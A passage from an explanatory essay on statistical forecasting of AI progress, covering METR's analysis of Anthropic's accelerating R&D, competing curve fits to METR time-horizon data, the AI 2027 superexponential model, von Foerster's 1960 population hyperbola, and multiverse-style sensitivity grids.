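| 12 months | 19.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 25.2 | 1.9 |
| 3 months | 36.8 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 months | 60.0 | 4.4 |

Anthropic's fit used more points than this calculation, but the pattern is the same. A later breakpoint makes the final piece steeper, even though the model and its score do not change. A ratio of 4.3 from a late breakpoint is therefore weak evidence of how fast Anthropic will progress next year.

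Claude Opus 4.7 then scored only 1.0 point above the old line, which Anthropic described as within the error bars of the historical trend. This suggested that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump. But Anthropic's slope ratio uses only record-setting models, and Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, so the most obvious evidence against an acceleration had no effect on the calculation.

The rule is defensible because a company may release a weaker model because it is cheaper to run, and such a model does not show how far the company's research has advanced. But a reader who saw only the ratio would not have known that the next release was back near the line, so it was useful that Anthropic published Opus 4.7's distance from the line.

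The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 later gave a ratio of about 1.7. By then, more models had come out after the change, so the result depended less on Mythos Preview. METR's November 2026 report put the ratio at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

### What the unreleased models added

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 among the unreleased models that raised METR's ratio above Anthropic's. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October 2026, respectively. METR also had an unreleased model from 2022.

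Data on newer internal models helped distinguish a one-time jump from a faster trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. If that were right, the newer internal models should have improved at the old rate from the higher level. He argues that they improved faster, so a single jump no longer explains the trend.

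Epoch AI's public data allow a rough check. A line through Anthropic's record-setting models on Epoch's index from February 2024 to September 2025 rises 13.2 points a year, and a line through the records from September 2025 to June 2026 rises 18.9, a ratio of 1.4. Without the last record, Claude Fable 5, the ratio is 1.2. These data exclude Mythos Preview and the three internal models, and Epoch's index is not identical to Anthropic's. The data are consistent with METR's conclusion that Anthropic sped up, but would not have established a doubling.

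| Data | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| AECI, Claude Mythos Preview card | 1.86 to 4.3 |
| AECI, Claude Haiku 5.5 card | About 1.7 |
| AECI with unreleased models, METR | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Epoch's index, Anthropic's public records to June 2026 | 1.4 |
| The same, without Claude Fable 5 | 1.2 |

Including internal models can also make the dates inconsistent. A public model usually enters a trend on its release date, which can be months after training ends. If an analyst dated the internal models by the end of training and the older ones by release, the newest points would move left on the chart and the line would become steeper. Suppose that, measured by release dates, a company made as much progress in 15 months as it had previously made in two years, a ratio of 1.6. Dating only the final model three months earlier would shorten the 15 months to 12 and raise the ratio to 2. Anyone who compares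 ratios with and without internal models should first check that all the models are dated by the same rule.

METR's overall judgement, based on more than the statistical interval, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It is sensible for this range to be wider than the statistical interval, because resampling scores cannot account for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing or whether the earlier period was typical. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that members of METR's team disagreed about the evidence.

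### Twice which rate?

A doubling matters partly because Anthropic uses one in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous. The policy's threshold for acceleration is twice the fastest sustained rate of earlier progress, a stricter test than twice the average rate.

METR's main baseline covers 19 months. Unless growth was constant throughout, the fastest sustained stretch was faster than the average. A stretch before March 2024 could have been even faster. The ratio that matters for the policy is therefore probably lower than the ratio to METR's baseline.

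For example, suppose the average earlier rate was 13.6 points a year, the slope in Anthropic's Opus 4.7 card. Growth at 1.9 times that rate is 25.8 points a year. If the fastest sustained rate was also 13.6, the threshold would be twice that, or 27.2, and current growth would be just below it. If Anthropic had once sustained 16 points a year, the threshold would be 32, and current growth would be 1.6 times the fastest earlier rate.

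METR's warning that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low has the same effect. Defining "sustained" also requires choosing a window. If any fast three months counted as sustained, a lucky pair of releases would qualify and set the threshold very high. Requiring two years would average out nearly every fast period and set the threshold lower.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so we can't tell from the AECI alone whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. People who have seen more of the evidence lean towards thinking it has. thezvi quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

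In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

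### The change and its cause

A breakpoint gives the date and size of a change but not its cause, and forecasts for 2027 depend a good deal on the cause. Growth could keep accelerating if AI systems are speeding up the research that produces better AI systems, but it could fall back if Anthropic found a better training method that others will soon exhaust.

METR estimated that AI use accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though according to Infobae it called this number very uncertain. If the estimate is right, AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in a pace that is now 1.9 times the old rate. Other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the old rate.

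The timing of the breakpoint does not support that estimate by itself. METR measured the change from October 2025, but it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025; AI's share grew later. A forecaster who treated October 2025 as the date when AI began to speed up AI research would be crediting AI alone with a change that probably had other causes too.

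METR therefore relies on other evidence about what caused the acceleration. It had access to Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including training compute, the efficiency of its algorithms, spending on AI agents and headcount. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This removes one important rival explanation, but it doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration, because researchers can also find better methods without AI's help.

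Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted human researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this would change soon. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. This was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. If AI made 55% of the necessary work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole project would go only twice as fast. The polls are therefore compatible with a company-wide doubling, but also with much smaller or larger effects, depending on how much work AI left unchanged.

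METR had reasons to expect a smaller effect. Research usually becomes harder as people use up the easy improvements, and AI progress depends on computing power that AI assistance does not supply. thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the prominent forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That makes it less likely that METR chose the baseline, even unconsciously, to confirm its expectations.

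The estimate could still be too high. METR noted that the AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI may be improving unusually fast. It also thought it might have given too little weight to causes other than AI. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's practical impact. In addition, a single slope after October 2025 averages over the whole year, so if progress was still speeding up at the end of that year, the current rate would be above 1.9.

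METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. The finding is therefore weak support for extending the faster slope through 2027.

### The missing evidence and Anthropic's response

Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication. According to thezvi, the removed material included the analysis of several bottlenecks. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say which findings depended on the redacted material. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for such an important question, and that much of the hidden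 evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. In his full statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR.

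That is a reasonable argument for hiding training methods, but a weaker one for hiding the numbers needed to test a slope ratio, such as each model's AECI score, its interval and the dating rule. Publishing these would show that Anthropic had progressed without showing how, though competitors could learn from the scores of unreleased models how far ahead it was.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its scaling policy. Readers will be able to compare that analysis with METR's result only if Anthropic reports the ratio for several breakpoints, with and without the unreleased models, and specifies which earlier period it counts as the fastest sustained one.

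## Why the same data support different curve shapes

Two joined lines let the growth rate change on a single date. Other curves let it change continuously, so choosing a curve also means assuming how growth will behave after the data end.

### Families of curves

In the table, h is the quantity being forecast, t is time and the other letters are constants.

| Family | Formula | Shape on a log scale |
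|---|---|---|
| Exponential | h = h₀ · 2^(t/T) | Straight line |
| Faster than exponential (quadratic version) | log₂ h = a + bt + ct², with c > 0 | Bends upwards, never vertical |
| Hyperbolic | h = K/(t* − t)^k | Bends upwards and becomes vertical at date t* |
| S-shaped (logistic) | h = M/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | Almost straight at first, then levels off at M |

A curve is "faster than exponential", or superexponential, if its doubling time keeps getting shorter. A hyperbola is an extreme case because it reaches infinity at a finite date.

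The S-curve has a ceiling, M, and an inflection point, m, the date when it reaches half its ceiling and stops bending upwards on an ordinary chart and starts bending downwards. Its percentage growth rate is proportional to 1 − h/M, where h is the curve's current value. This rate is only 10% below its initial level when h is a tenth of the ceiling, and has halved by the inflection point. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* describes the curve as looking nearly exponential at first and nearly linear around the inflection point. If all the measurements come from the lowest tenth of an S-curve, they contain almost no information about its ceiling.

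### Curvature and the ends of a series

The simplest way to look for curvature is to add the term ct² to a straight line on the log scale. The growth rate at time t is then b + 2ct, so a positive c means acceleration and a negative c means slowing. For the six invented readings used earlier (0, 1, 3, 3, 4 and 6), the true value of c is zero and the true value in year 10 is 10.

| Readings in the fit | Fitted c | Apparent shape | Forecast for year 10 |
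|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.02 | Nearly straight | 12.1 |
| Last four | 0.50 | Accelerating | 31.0 |
| All but the last | −0.14 | Slowing | 1.3 |

The curve fitted to the last four readings passes exactly through all four, even though two of them are one doubling too high. Its forecast for year 10 is 21 doublings above the true value, or about two million times as high. Without the last reading, the fitted curve peaks midway through year 5 and then falls.

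The estimate of c depends on how the ends of the series compare with its middle. Raising either end reading by one doubling raises c by 0.09, while raising either of the two middle readings by the same amount lowers it by 0.07. Changing the remaining two has little effect. In a long, evenly spaced series, an end point has twice the weight of a point in the middle. This is unfortunate for METR's time horizons, because the newest models have the widest error bars and the oldest needed a special set of very short tasks.

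Curvature is also harder to estimate than slope. With evenly spaced points, the standard error of c scales as the window's length to the power −5/2, so halving the window multiplies it by about 5.7, compared with 2.8 for the slope. Even with all six readings, the 95% interval for c runs from about −0.30 to 0.33.

### An S-curve with its inflection point in 2025

Kwa and colleagues considered an S-curve for METR's horizons and put its inflection point far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They mainly aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile. They called continued exponential growth plausible and did not claim to have proved that progress was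 levelling off.

The inflection date implies a ceiling. *tdko's shortform*, a series of forum comments, lists METR's horizons for the models released on either side of that date, 92 minutes for o3 in April and 110 minutes for Grok 4 in July. The curve must therefore have been at roughly 100 minutes at its inflection in early June, which makes its ceiling about 3.4 hours.

The S-curve fits the 15 horizons closely, with an average squared error that corresponds to a typical miss of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to minimize squared errors in minutes, while METR minimized squared errors in logarithms. Measuring both curves' errors in minutes therefore favours the S-curve, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are not fair.

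### Minutes or logarithms

Like a straight line, a curve fitted to raw minutes depends mostly on the latest models. If a curve misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 by the same percentage, the squared error in minutes is about 400 times as large for the newer model.

A curve fitted to raw minutes can therefore be badly wrong about the early models and still fit well overall. An S-curve with a ceiling of 3.4 hours and an inflection point in June 2025, if it also passes close to the other 2025 models, gives the original GPT-4 a horizon of less than a minute, whereas METR measured more than five. An error of five minutes hardly affects the fit in minutes, but on a log scale it is more than two doublings. Although the data begin in 2019, the fit depends almost entirely on 2024 and 2025, much as if the forecaster had picked a late start date.

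METR reports in its account of the measure's limits that the error bars have usually been a factor of about two in each direction, and wider for recent models. Errors that grow in proportion to the horizon suit a logarithmic fit, which Epoch AI also uses for this series. Fitting raw values would make sense if a typical measurement error were the same number of minutes for every model.

### The forecast against later models

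The early inflection point depends on very few models. An S-curve reaches its inflection point when the minutes gained per month stop rising. On the older suite, horizons rose by about 12 minutes a month from o3 to GPT-5 and about 10 minutes a month from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out. METR had published a horizon for Opus 4.5, 289 minutes on the older suite, before Ge and colleagues posted their paper in February 2026, but the model is not among their 15. If Opus 4.5 replaces GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the last point, the gain after GPT-5 is about 42 minutes a month and the slowdown disappears. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so this one model could not rule out a ceiling of 3.4 hours, but it was still a poor time to conclude that the inflection point had passed.

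Later measurements contradicted the S-curve more clearly. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, or 3.5 times the ceiling. METR had changed its task suite by then, but according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the change raised the horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by only 55% and 11%. Even METR's lower estimates for Opus 4.6 (about 7 hours) and GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3 hours) were well above the ceiling.

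Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, which has fared better. It treats an AI model's horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning, and puts their inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered S-curves can look exponential until the last one levels off. On this view, past growth came from a series of separate advances and will stop unless developers find another advance as large as reasoning.

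That is a serious argument, but the data so far provide little test of it because the two-part model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. Opus 4.6's horizon was probably above both forecasts, since doubling every 196 days from GPT-5's horizon on the enlarged suite would have given only 6.8 hours by February. METR then changed its measure in November, so there is no simple way to extend the old series past the date when the two forecasts separate.

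The conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), kept the claim that the inflection point had passed, and added a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### Calling a plateau too early

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander used the S-curve paper as his leading example of a recurring mistake. He accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but argues that this need not happen just when someone analyses it. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to flatten out, and energy forecasters repeatedly expected growth in solar power to stop, but both trends continued. The first AI model released after the S-curve analysis was also well above the level that the analysis forecast.

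Alexander chose these examples because the forecasts were wrong, so they show that forecasters can call a plateau too early, but not how often they do. He gives one example of a trend that did level off, the airspeed record, which stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h. He also had a stake in the argument because he wrote the text of *AI 2027*, a scenario whose forecasts assume fast growth.

He argues that the best forecast comes from understanding what causes the trend. Someone without that understanding should expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has, a rule called Lindy's Law. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted T years has a probability of T/(T + s) of lasting at least s more years. If AI's current trend began in 2019, it had lasted seven years by 2026, which gives a 22% chance that it will end within the next two.

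This calculation also needs a start date, and Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed. If growth sped up in 2024, as Epoch AI's and METR's data suggest, the current trend was about two years old when he wrote, and the chance of a change within the next two years was about 50%. That change could be a slowdown or another acceleration. The rule is a useful reply to someone who expects a plateau simply because all exponentials end, but it gives no strong reason to expect several more years at the current rate.

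### Four curves with similar scores

Several shapes can fit METR's data about equally well, even when an analyst treats them all the same way. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* used a Bayesian model that estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each task, much like Epoch AI's index. Difficulty can differ between tasks of the same length. The analysis then assumed that ability followed one of four curves over time. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon.

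The forecasts below are average dates for reaching each horizon at 50% success, with 95% intervals in brackets. The reanalysis links the 125-year threshold to AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated coding.

| Curve for ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 [March 2028–May 2029] | July 2032 [June 2031–October 2033] |
| Quadratic | November 2027 [March 2027–October 2028] | December 2029 [July 2028–March 2032] |
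| Power law | January 2028 [May 2027–January 2029] | June 2030 [December 2028–January 2033] |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight-line and quadratic forecasts differ by 10 months at the nearer threshold and 31 months at the further one. Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were correct, so none of them covers the uncertainty about shape. The intervals are also too narrow because the reanalysis treated the human task times as exact, a limitation it acknowledges.

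The comparison of fits used a score that estimates how well each curve would predict results left out of the data. The four scores differed by at most about 6 points, too little to favor any one curve. This kind of score measures predictions within the period covered by the data, where the curves are close together, so it gives little guidance on which curve to use for 2030, when they are far apart.

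Conclusions drawn within one family of curves can also look stronger than they are. The power-law curve can speed up or slow down, and the data favoured speeding up. But the S-curve, which slows down, fitted about as well, so the data don't rule out slower growth. The analysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date stayed close to what the analyst had assumed before using the data, so METR's results contained almost no information about when that would happen.

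A METR researcher replied that the fits had left out data going back to GPT-2, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the full period best. An updated version included the older models. The curves' scores then differed by only about 3 points, and the older models added a bend that a single smooth curve fit poorly. The extra years of data did not settle which shape was right, partly because none of the four curves allowed for an abrupt change in 2024.

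### The AI 2027 curve

AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, which included a forecast of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of a company's best programmers much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters gave a 40–45% probability that METR's horizon at 80% success would grow superexponentially. In their superexponential curve, the horizon started at 15 minutes, the first doubling took 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

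titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), worked out what this rule implies. If the first doubling takes T₀ months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the time needed for n doublings is

t = T₀[1 − (1 − α)ⁿ]/α.

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ approaches zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only T₀/α months. Solving for the horizon gives

H(t) = H₀(1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2/ln(1 − α)).

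With α = 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6, and the curve is a hyperbola that reaches infinity after 45 months. The starting horizon, H₀, doesn't affect that date, so a model that began with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach infinity at the same time as one that began at 15 minutes. The original forecast also set α to 10% with no uncertainty, although the date depends directly on α.

titotal, who is a computational physicist, then showed how little METR's data could say about such a curve. Both of the following curves have three adjustable constants and fit the 11 horizons then available almost equally well. One is the AI 2027 formula with α = 8.4%, which gives an infinite horizon by 2030. The other is a quadratic on the log scale, which gives a horizon of a few months. titotal also drew six curves, each with a plausible reason for ignoring some of the data, whose dates for a superhuman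 coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

A widely shared graph made the superexponential curve look better supported than it was. It left out the two earliest points, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The forecasters told titotal that those models' time horizons were too short to be meaningful, but the graph included GPT-3.5, with a horizon of 8 seconds, while omitting GPT-3, with a horizon of 2 seconds. Adding the missing points made the fit look worse. The curve also did not come from the forecasting model. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, confirmed that he had meant it only as a rough illustration.

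The difference matters when checking the forecast. In August 2025, tdko noted that the graph's curve reached 4 hours at the end of that year, while GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, and took this as strong evidence against the superexponential model. A METR researcher later gave 42 minutes for the latest point at the time, probably Claude Opus 4.5. The graph's curve was clearly too high, but the published formula above, started in April 2025, gives only about 65 minutes by December, before adding the forecasters' separate allowance for AI speeding up research. That is much closer to the data than the graph people used to judge the formula.

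The forecasters agreed with titotal that many curves fit the data, but they defended the superexponential shape and said they should have given it more than 45%. Their two main arguments were conceptual. The first was that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by METR's definition, so growth must become superexponential before AI reaches that level. They also think that long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so going from a one-year horizon to two years should be easier than going from one minute to two. On the starting horizon, they replied that a model with a shorter horizon should also start with a longer doubling time, which would move the whole curve later.

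That last reply answers the nanosecond example, but α remains largely a matter of judgement. The forecasters' later model used a central value of 8% instead of 10%. If the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, this change moves the date of infinity from 45 to 56 months after the start. METR accepts that there is a good argument for eventual superexponential growth, but warns that varying α alone can move AI Futures Project's date for an Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

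Correcting the errors and weaknesses that titotal and another critic had found, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 in the version of the model based on time horizons. The probability of reaching one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

### Infinite population in 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to world population. As IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) recounts, they had 24 estimates covering about 2,000 years, and argued that people's ability to communicate and cooperate let them grow faster than exponentially. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes their growth equation as dN/dt = aN^(1+k), with k close to 1. In other words, a population twice as large grows at about twice the percentage rate. Solving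 it with their estimates gives

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Each doubling takes about half the time that remains, and the population becomes infinite in November 2026. The estimated date had an uncertainty of 5.5 years. The exact day, 13 November, was also von Foerster's 115th birthday, which Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* (2026) takes as a sign that he was partly joking.

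The formula matched the estimates to within about 7% on average, but the date when its population becomes infinite comes mainly from estimates for the last century or two before 1960. Moving that date by 10 years changes the formula's population for 1958 by about 14%. It changes the population for the year 0 by only 0.5%, far less than the uncertainty in estimates for the Roman era. The early estimates still help determine the curve's overall shape.

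Later analysis also suggests that the hyperbola never described the whole 2,000 years. Using data up to 2023, Yakovenko found in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* that growth became hyperbolic only around 1700. Extending that phase gives an infinite population in 2030. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told the Austrian press agency that the 1960 model agrees extremely well with the data from 1600 to the middle of the 20th century. The date of infinity was also less certain than it looked, since *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonably good fit by raising the exponent from 0.99 to 1.17 and moving the date to about 2100.

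Von Foerster and his colleagues thought the predictions their equation would have given in the past supported it. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But they measured these errors against the date from their own fit, so the comparison showed only that the estimates were converging. It didn't test whether growth would continue in the same way.

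Population growth began to depart from the formula soon after it was published. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), says the percentage growth rate peaked in the early 1960s. Under the formula, it would have kept rising, from about 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990.

This took much longer to show in the total population, because the total had been running above the curve. Umpleby's article *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* appeared in 1987, and Willms puts the population ahead of schedule even in 1994. The historian Alan MacEachern estimates that it fell behind around 1993, and the two accounts are compatible if the curve and the population were nearly equal then. For 2020, the formula gave about 27 billion people, but the world had fewer than 8 billion. Anyone who checked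 the forecast only against the total would have thought it was doing well for some 30 years after the growth rate peaked.

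## Showing results for every reasonable window

A forecaster who publishes only one curve leaves readers to guess what other reasonable choices would have produced. To build a sensitivity grid, a forecaster lists the defensible start dates, rules for including data and types of curve, then fits every combination and publishes all the results.

### Building a grid

Suppose a forecaster uses the six invented readings from earlier (0, 1, 3, 3, 4 and 6 in years 0 to 5) to predict the value in year 10, which will turn out to be 10. The forecaster can defend starting the data in year 0, 1 or 2. They could keep every reading or only those that set a new record, which drops year 3 because it ties with year 2. They could fit a straight line or a quadratic.

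That makes 12 combinations. One would fit a quadratic, which has three constants, to only three readings, so the curve would pass through them exactly whatever their values. The forecaster removes that combination and fits the other 11.

| Start date | Line, all readings | Line, records only | Quadratic, all readings | Quadratic, records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.1 | 10.3 |
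| Year 1 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Year 2 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 31.0 | Not fitted |

With a straight line, changing the start date and the inclusion rule moves the forecast by at most 1.2 doublings. With all readings included, switching from a line to a quadratic adds 0.9 doublings if the window starts in year 0, but 20.5 if it starts in year 2. A forecaster who began with the line from year 0 and changed one choice at a time would have seen no forecast above 12.1 doublings, and would have missed the forecast of 31 that appears in the full grid.

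The choices of start date and tasks interact in the same way in real data. When METR enlarged its task suite, the doubling time measured since 2019 barely changed, but the doubling time measured since 2023 fell by a fifth.

### Multiverses and specification curves

Steegen et al. (2016) proposed this kind of grid for psychology in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They called it a multiverse because one set of raw observations can produce many data sets, depending on how researchers process it.

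Their example was a pair of studies that linked women's fertility during the menstrual cycle to their religious and political attitudes, with opposite effects for single women and women in relationships. Turning the answers into data required five choices, such as which days to count as fertile. Where they could, Steegen et al. took alternatives from the original researchers' earlier papers, so those researchers would probably have found them reasonable. After removing contradictory combinations, they had 120 versions of the first study's data and 210 of the second's.

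In the first study, the original analysis had found a significant effect on religiosity (p = 0.012), but only 7 of the 120 versions did, and chance alone would produce about 6 on average. In the second study, 42% to 57% of results were significant for four of the five outcomes, and 8% were significant for the other.

Steegen et al. then laid out the p-values in a grid to find which choices made them vary. For attitudes to social issues, the result depended largely on how they classified women who said they were dating or involved with only one partner. The effect was almost always significant if these women counted as single, but not significant if they counted as in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed that choice and cut the two grids to 40 and 70 versions.

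Forecasters can also use a grid of results to decide what to measure next. Removing GPT-4 lowered Epoch AI's ratio of later to earlier growth from 2.2 to 1.3, and GPT-4's score has a wide uncertainty interval. Testing GPT-4 on more benchmarks would therefore help more than fitting another curve.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed a similar method in *Specification Curve* (2015) and published the final version in 2020. They include an analysis only if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not duplicate another. They then sort the estimates from lowest to highest and mark the choices behind each one underneath. According to FORRT's glossary entry *Specification Curve Analysis*, the method differs from a multiverse analysis in its graphs and its use of statistical tests.

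Simonsohn and colleagues tried this method on a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. They identified 1,728 reasonable analyses, whose estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates were positive, but only 37 analyses found a statistically significant effect in the claimed direction. Four published critiques had each argued for a different analysis. They showed that readers did not need to choose among these, because changing almost any arbitrary choice in the original analysis made the effect nonsignificant.

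To judge all 1,728 results together, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes, which removed any real link between names and deaths, and reran every analysis. They repeated this many times to see what results to expect if names had no effect.

A forecaster can't shuffle release dates in the same way, because that would remove the growth along with any acceleration. The nearest equivalent is to simulate series without a change, as Christiano did for US output, and run the whole grid on each.

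### METR's date for a one-month horizon

Kwa and colleagues tested how sensitive their forecast date for AI reaching a one-month time horizon was to each source of uncertainty. For each source, they perturbed the data 10,000 times and recalculated the date each time. Their chart has a row for each source, with a box showing the middle half of the dates and lines extending to the middle 80%.

| Source of uncertainty | What they varied |
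|---|---|
| Tasks | Which tasks were in the suite, by random resampling |
| Runs | Which attempts counted, by random resampling |
| Models | Which models were in the fit, by random resampling |
| Weighting and regularization | Ten combinations of how much large families of similar tasks counted and how strongly the fit favoured shallow success curves |
| Human times | Each task's length, multiplied by a random factor |
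| Recent trend only | The window, restricted to 2024–2025 |

Changing the data window moved the forecast date most. Restricting the data to 2024–2025 left only seven frontier models and brought the central date forward from mid-2029 to around the end of 2027, with some results as early as late 2026. The main analysis had an 80% interval about two years wide.

The paper's introduction puts the upper end of its main range at mid-2031, but the closing summary gives an 80% interval that ends in mid-2030, which matches the two-year width. Both ranges leave out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work. Kwa and colleagues thought these two sources accounted for most of their uncertainty.

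They also checked choices not shown in the chart. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% changed the doubling time only from 207 days to 204. Changing the benchmark made a much larger difference. The doubling time was around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. If growth started from o3's horizon of 110 minutes, the shorter doubling time would produce a one-month horizon about 16 months sooner.

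But SWE-bench Verified is the weaker evidence of the two benchmarks. Its task times are estimates of how long an engineer who already knew the code would take. When METR paid people to do four tasks labelled as taking under 15 minutes, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. If the labels are too short mainly for easy tasks, they lower the horizons of weak models and make growth look too fast. A grid should show the 70-day result with this warning, since readers might otherwise give it the same weight as the 143-day one.

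### METR's correction of March 2026

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated time horizons. It had been fitting each model's success curve with a penalty on β², the square of the curve's steepness. The penalty made every curve too shallow, which moved the point of 50% success to longer tasks for strong models and tended to move it to shorter tasks for weak ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

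The correction has only a modest effect on growth. If it had cut the horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by the full 20% and left GPT-4 unchanged, the doubling time from the four-model line would rise from 152 days to about 160, and the forecast date of a one-month horizon would be about three months later. A forecaster should correct a mistake like this and leave the faulty version out of the grid, because it was never a reasonable alternative.

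The mistake led METR to test other choices, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon. It tried 11 other ways of relating task length to success. The reasonable ones gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. METR compared their accuracy by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, refitting the curve and predicting the model's results on that family. A curve with the same steepness for every model was the most accurate, and several others, including METR's own, were nearly as accurate.

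METR was least sure about errors in the human times. It estimated that 80% of individual human attempts were within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of 4. To see what these errors did to the horizon, METR added more of them. Let λ be the amount of added noise, with λ = 1 matching the amount already present. METR fitted

horizon with added noise / measured horizon = exp(kλ),

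where k is the rate at which noise inflates the horizon. Setting λ = −1 gives the estimated horizon without noise, which is the measured horizon times exp(−k). METR combined this adjustment with different success curves, with and without the public tasks. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6.

| Success curve | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
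| Curve that allows rare failures on easy tasks | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Same steepness for every model | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Survival curve, which treats a failure like a death | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

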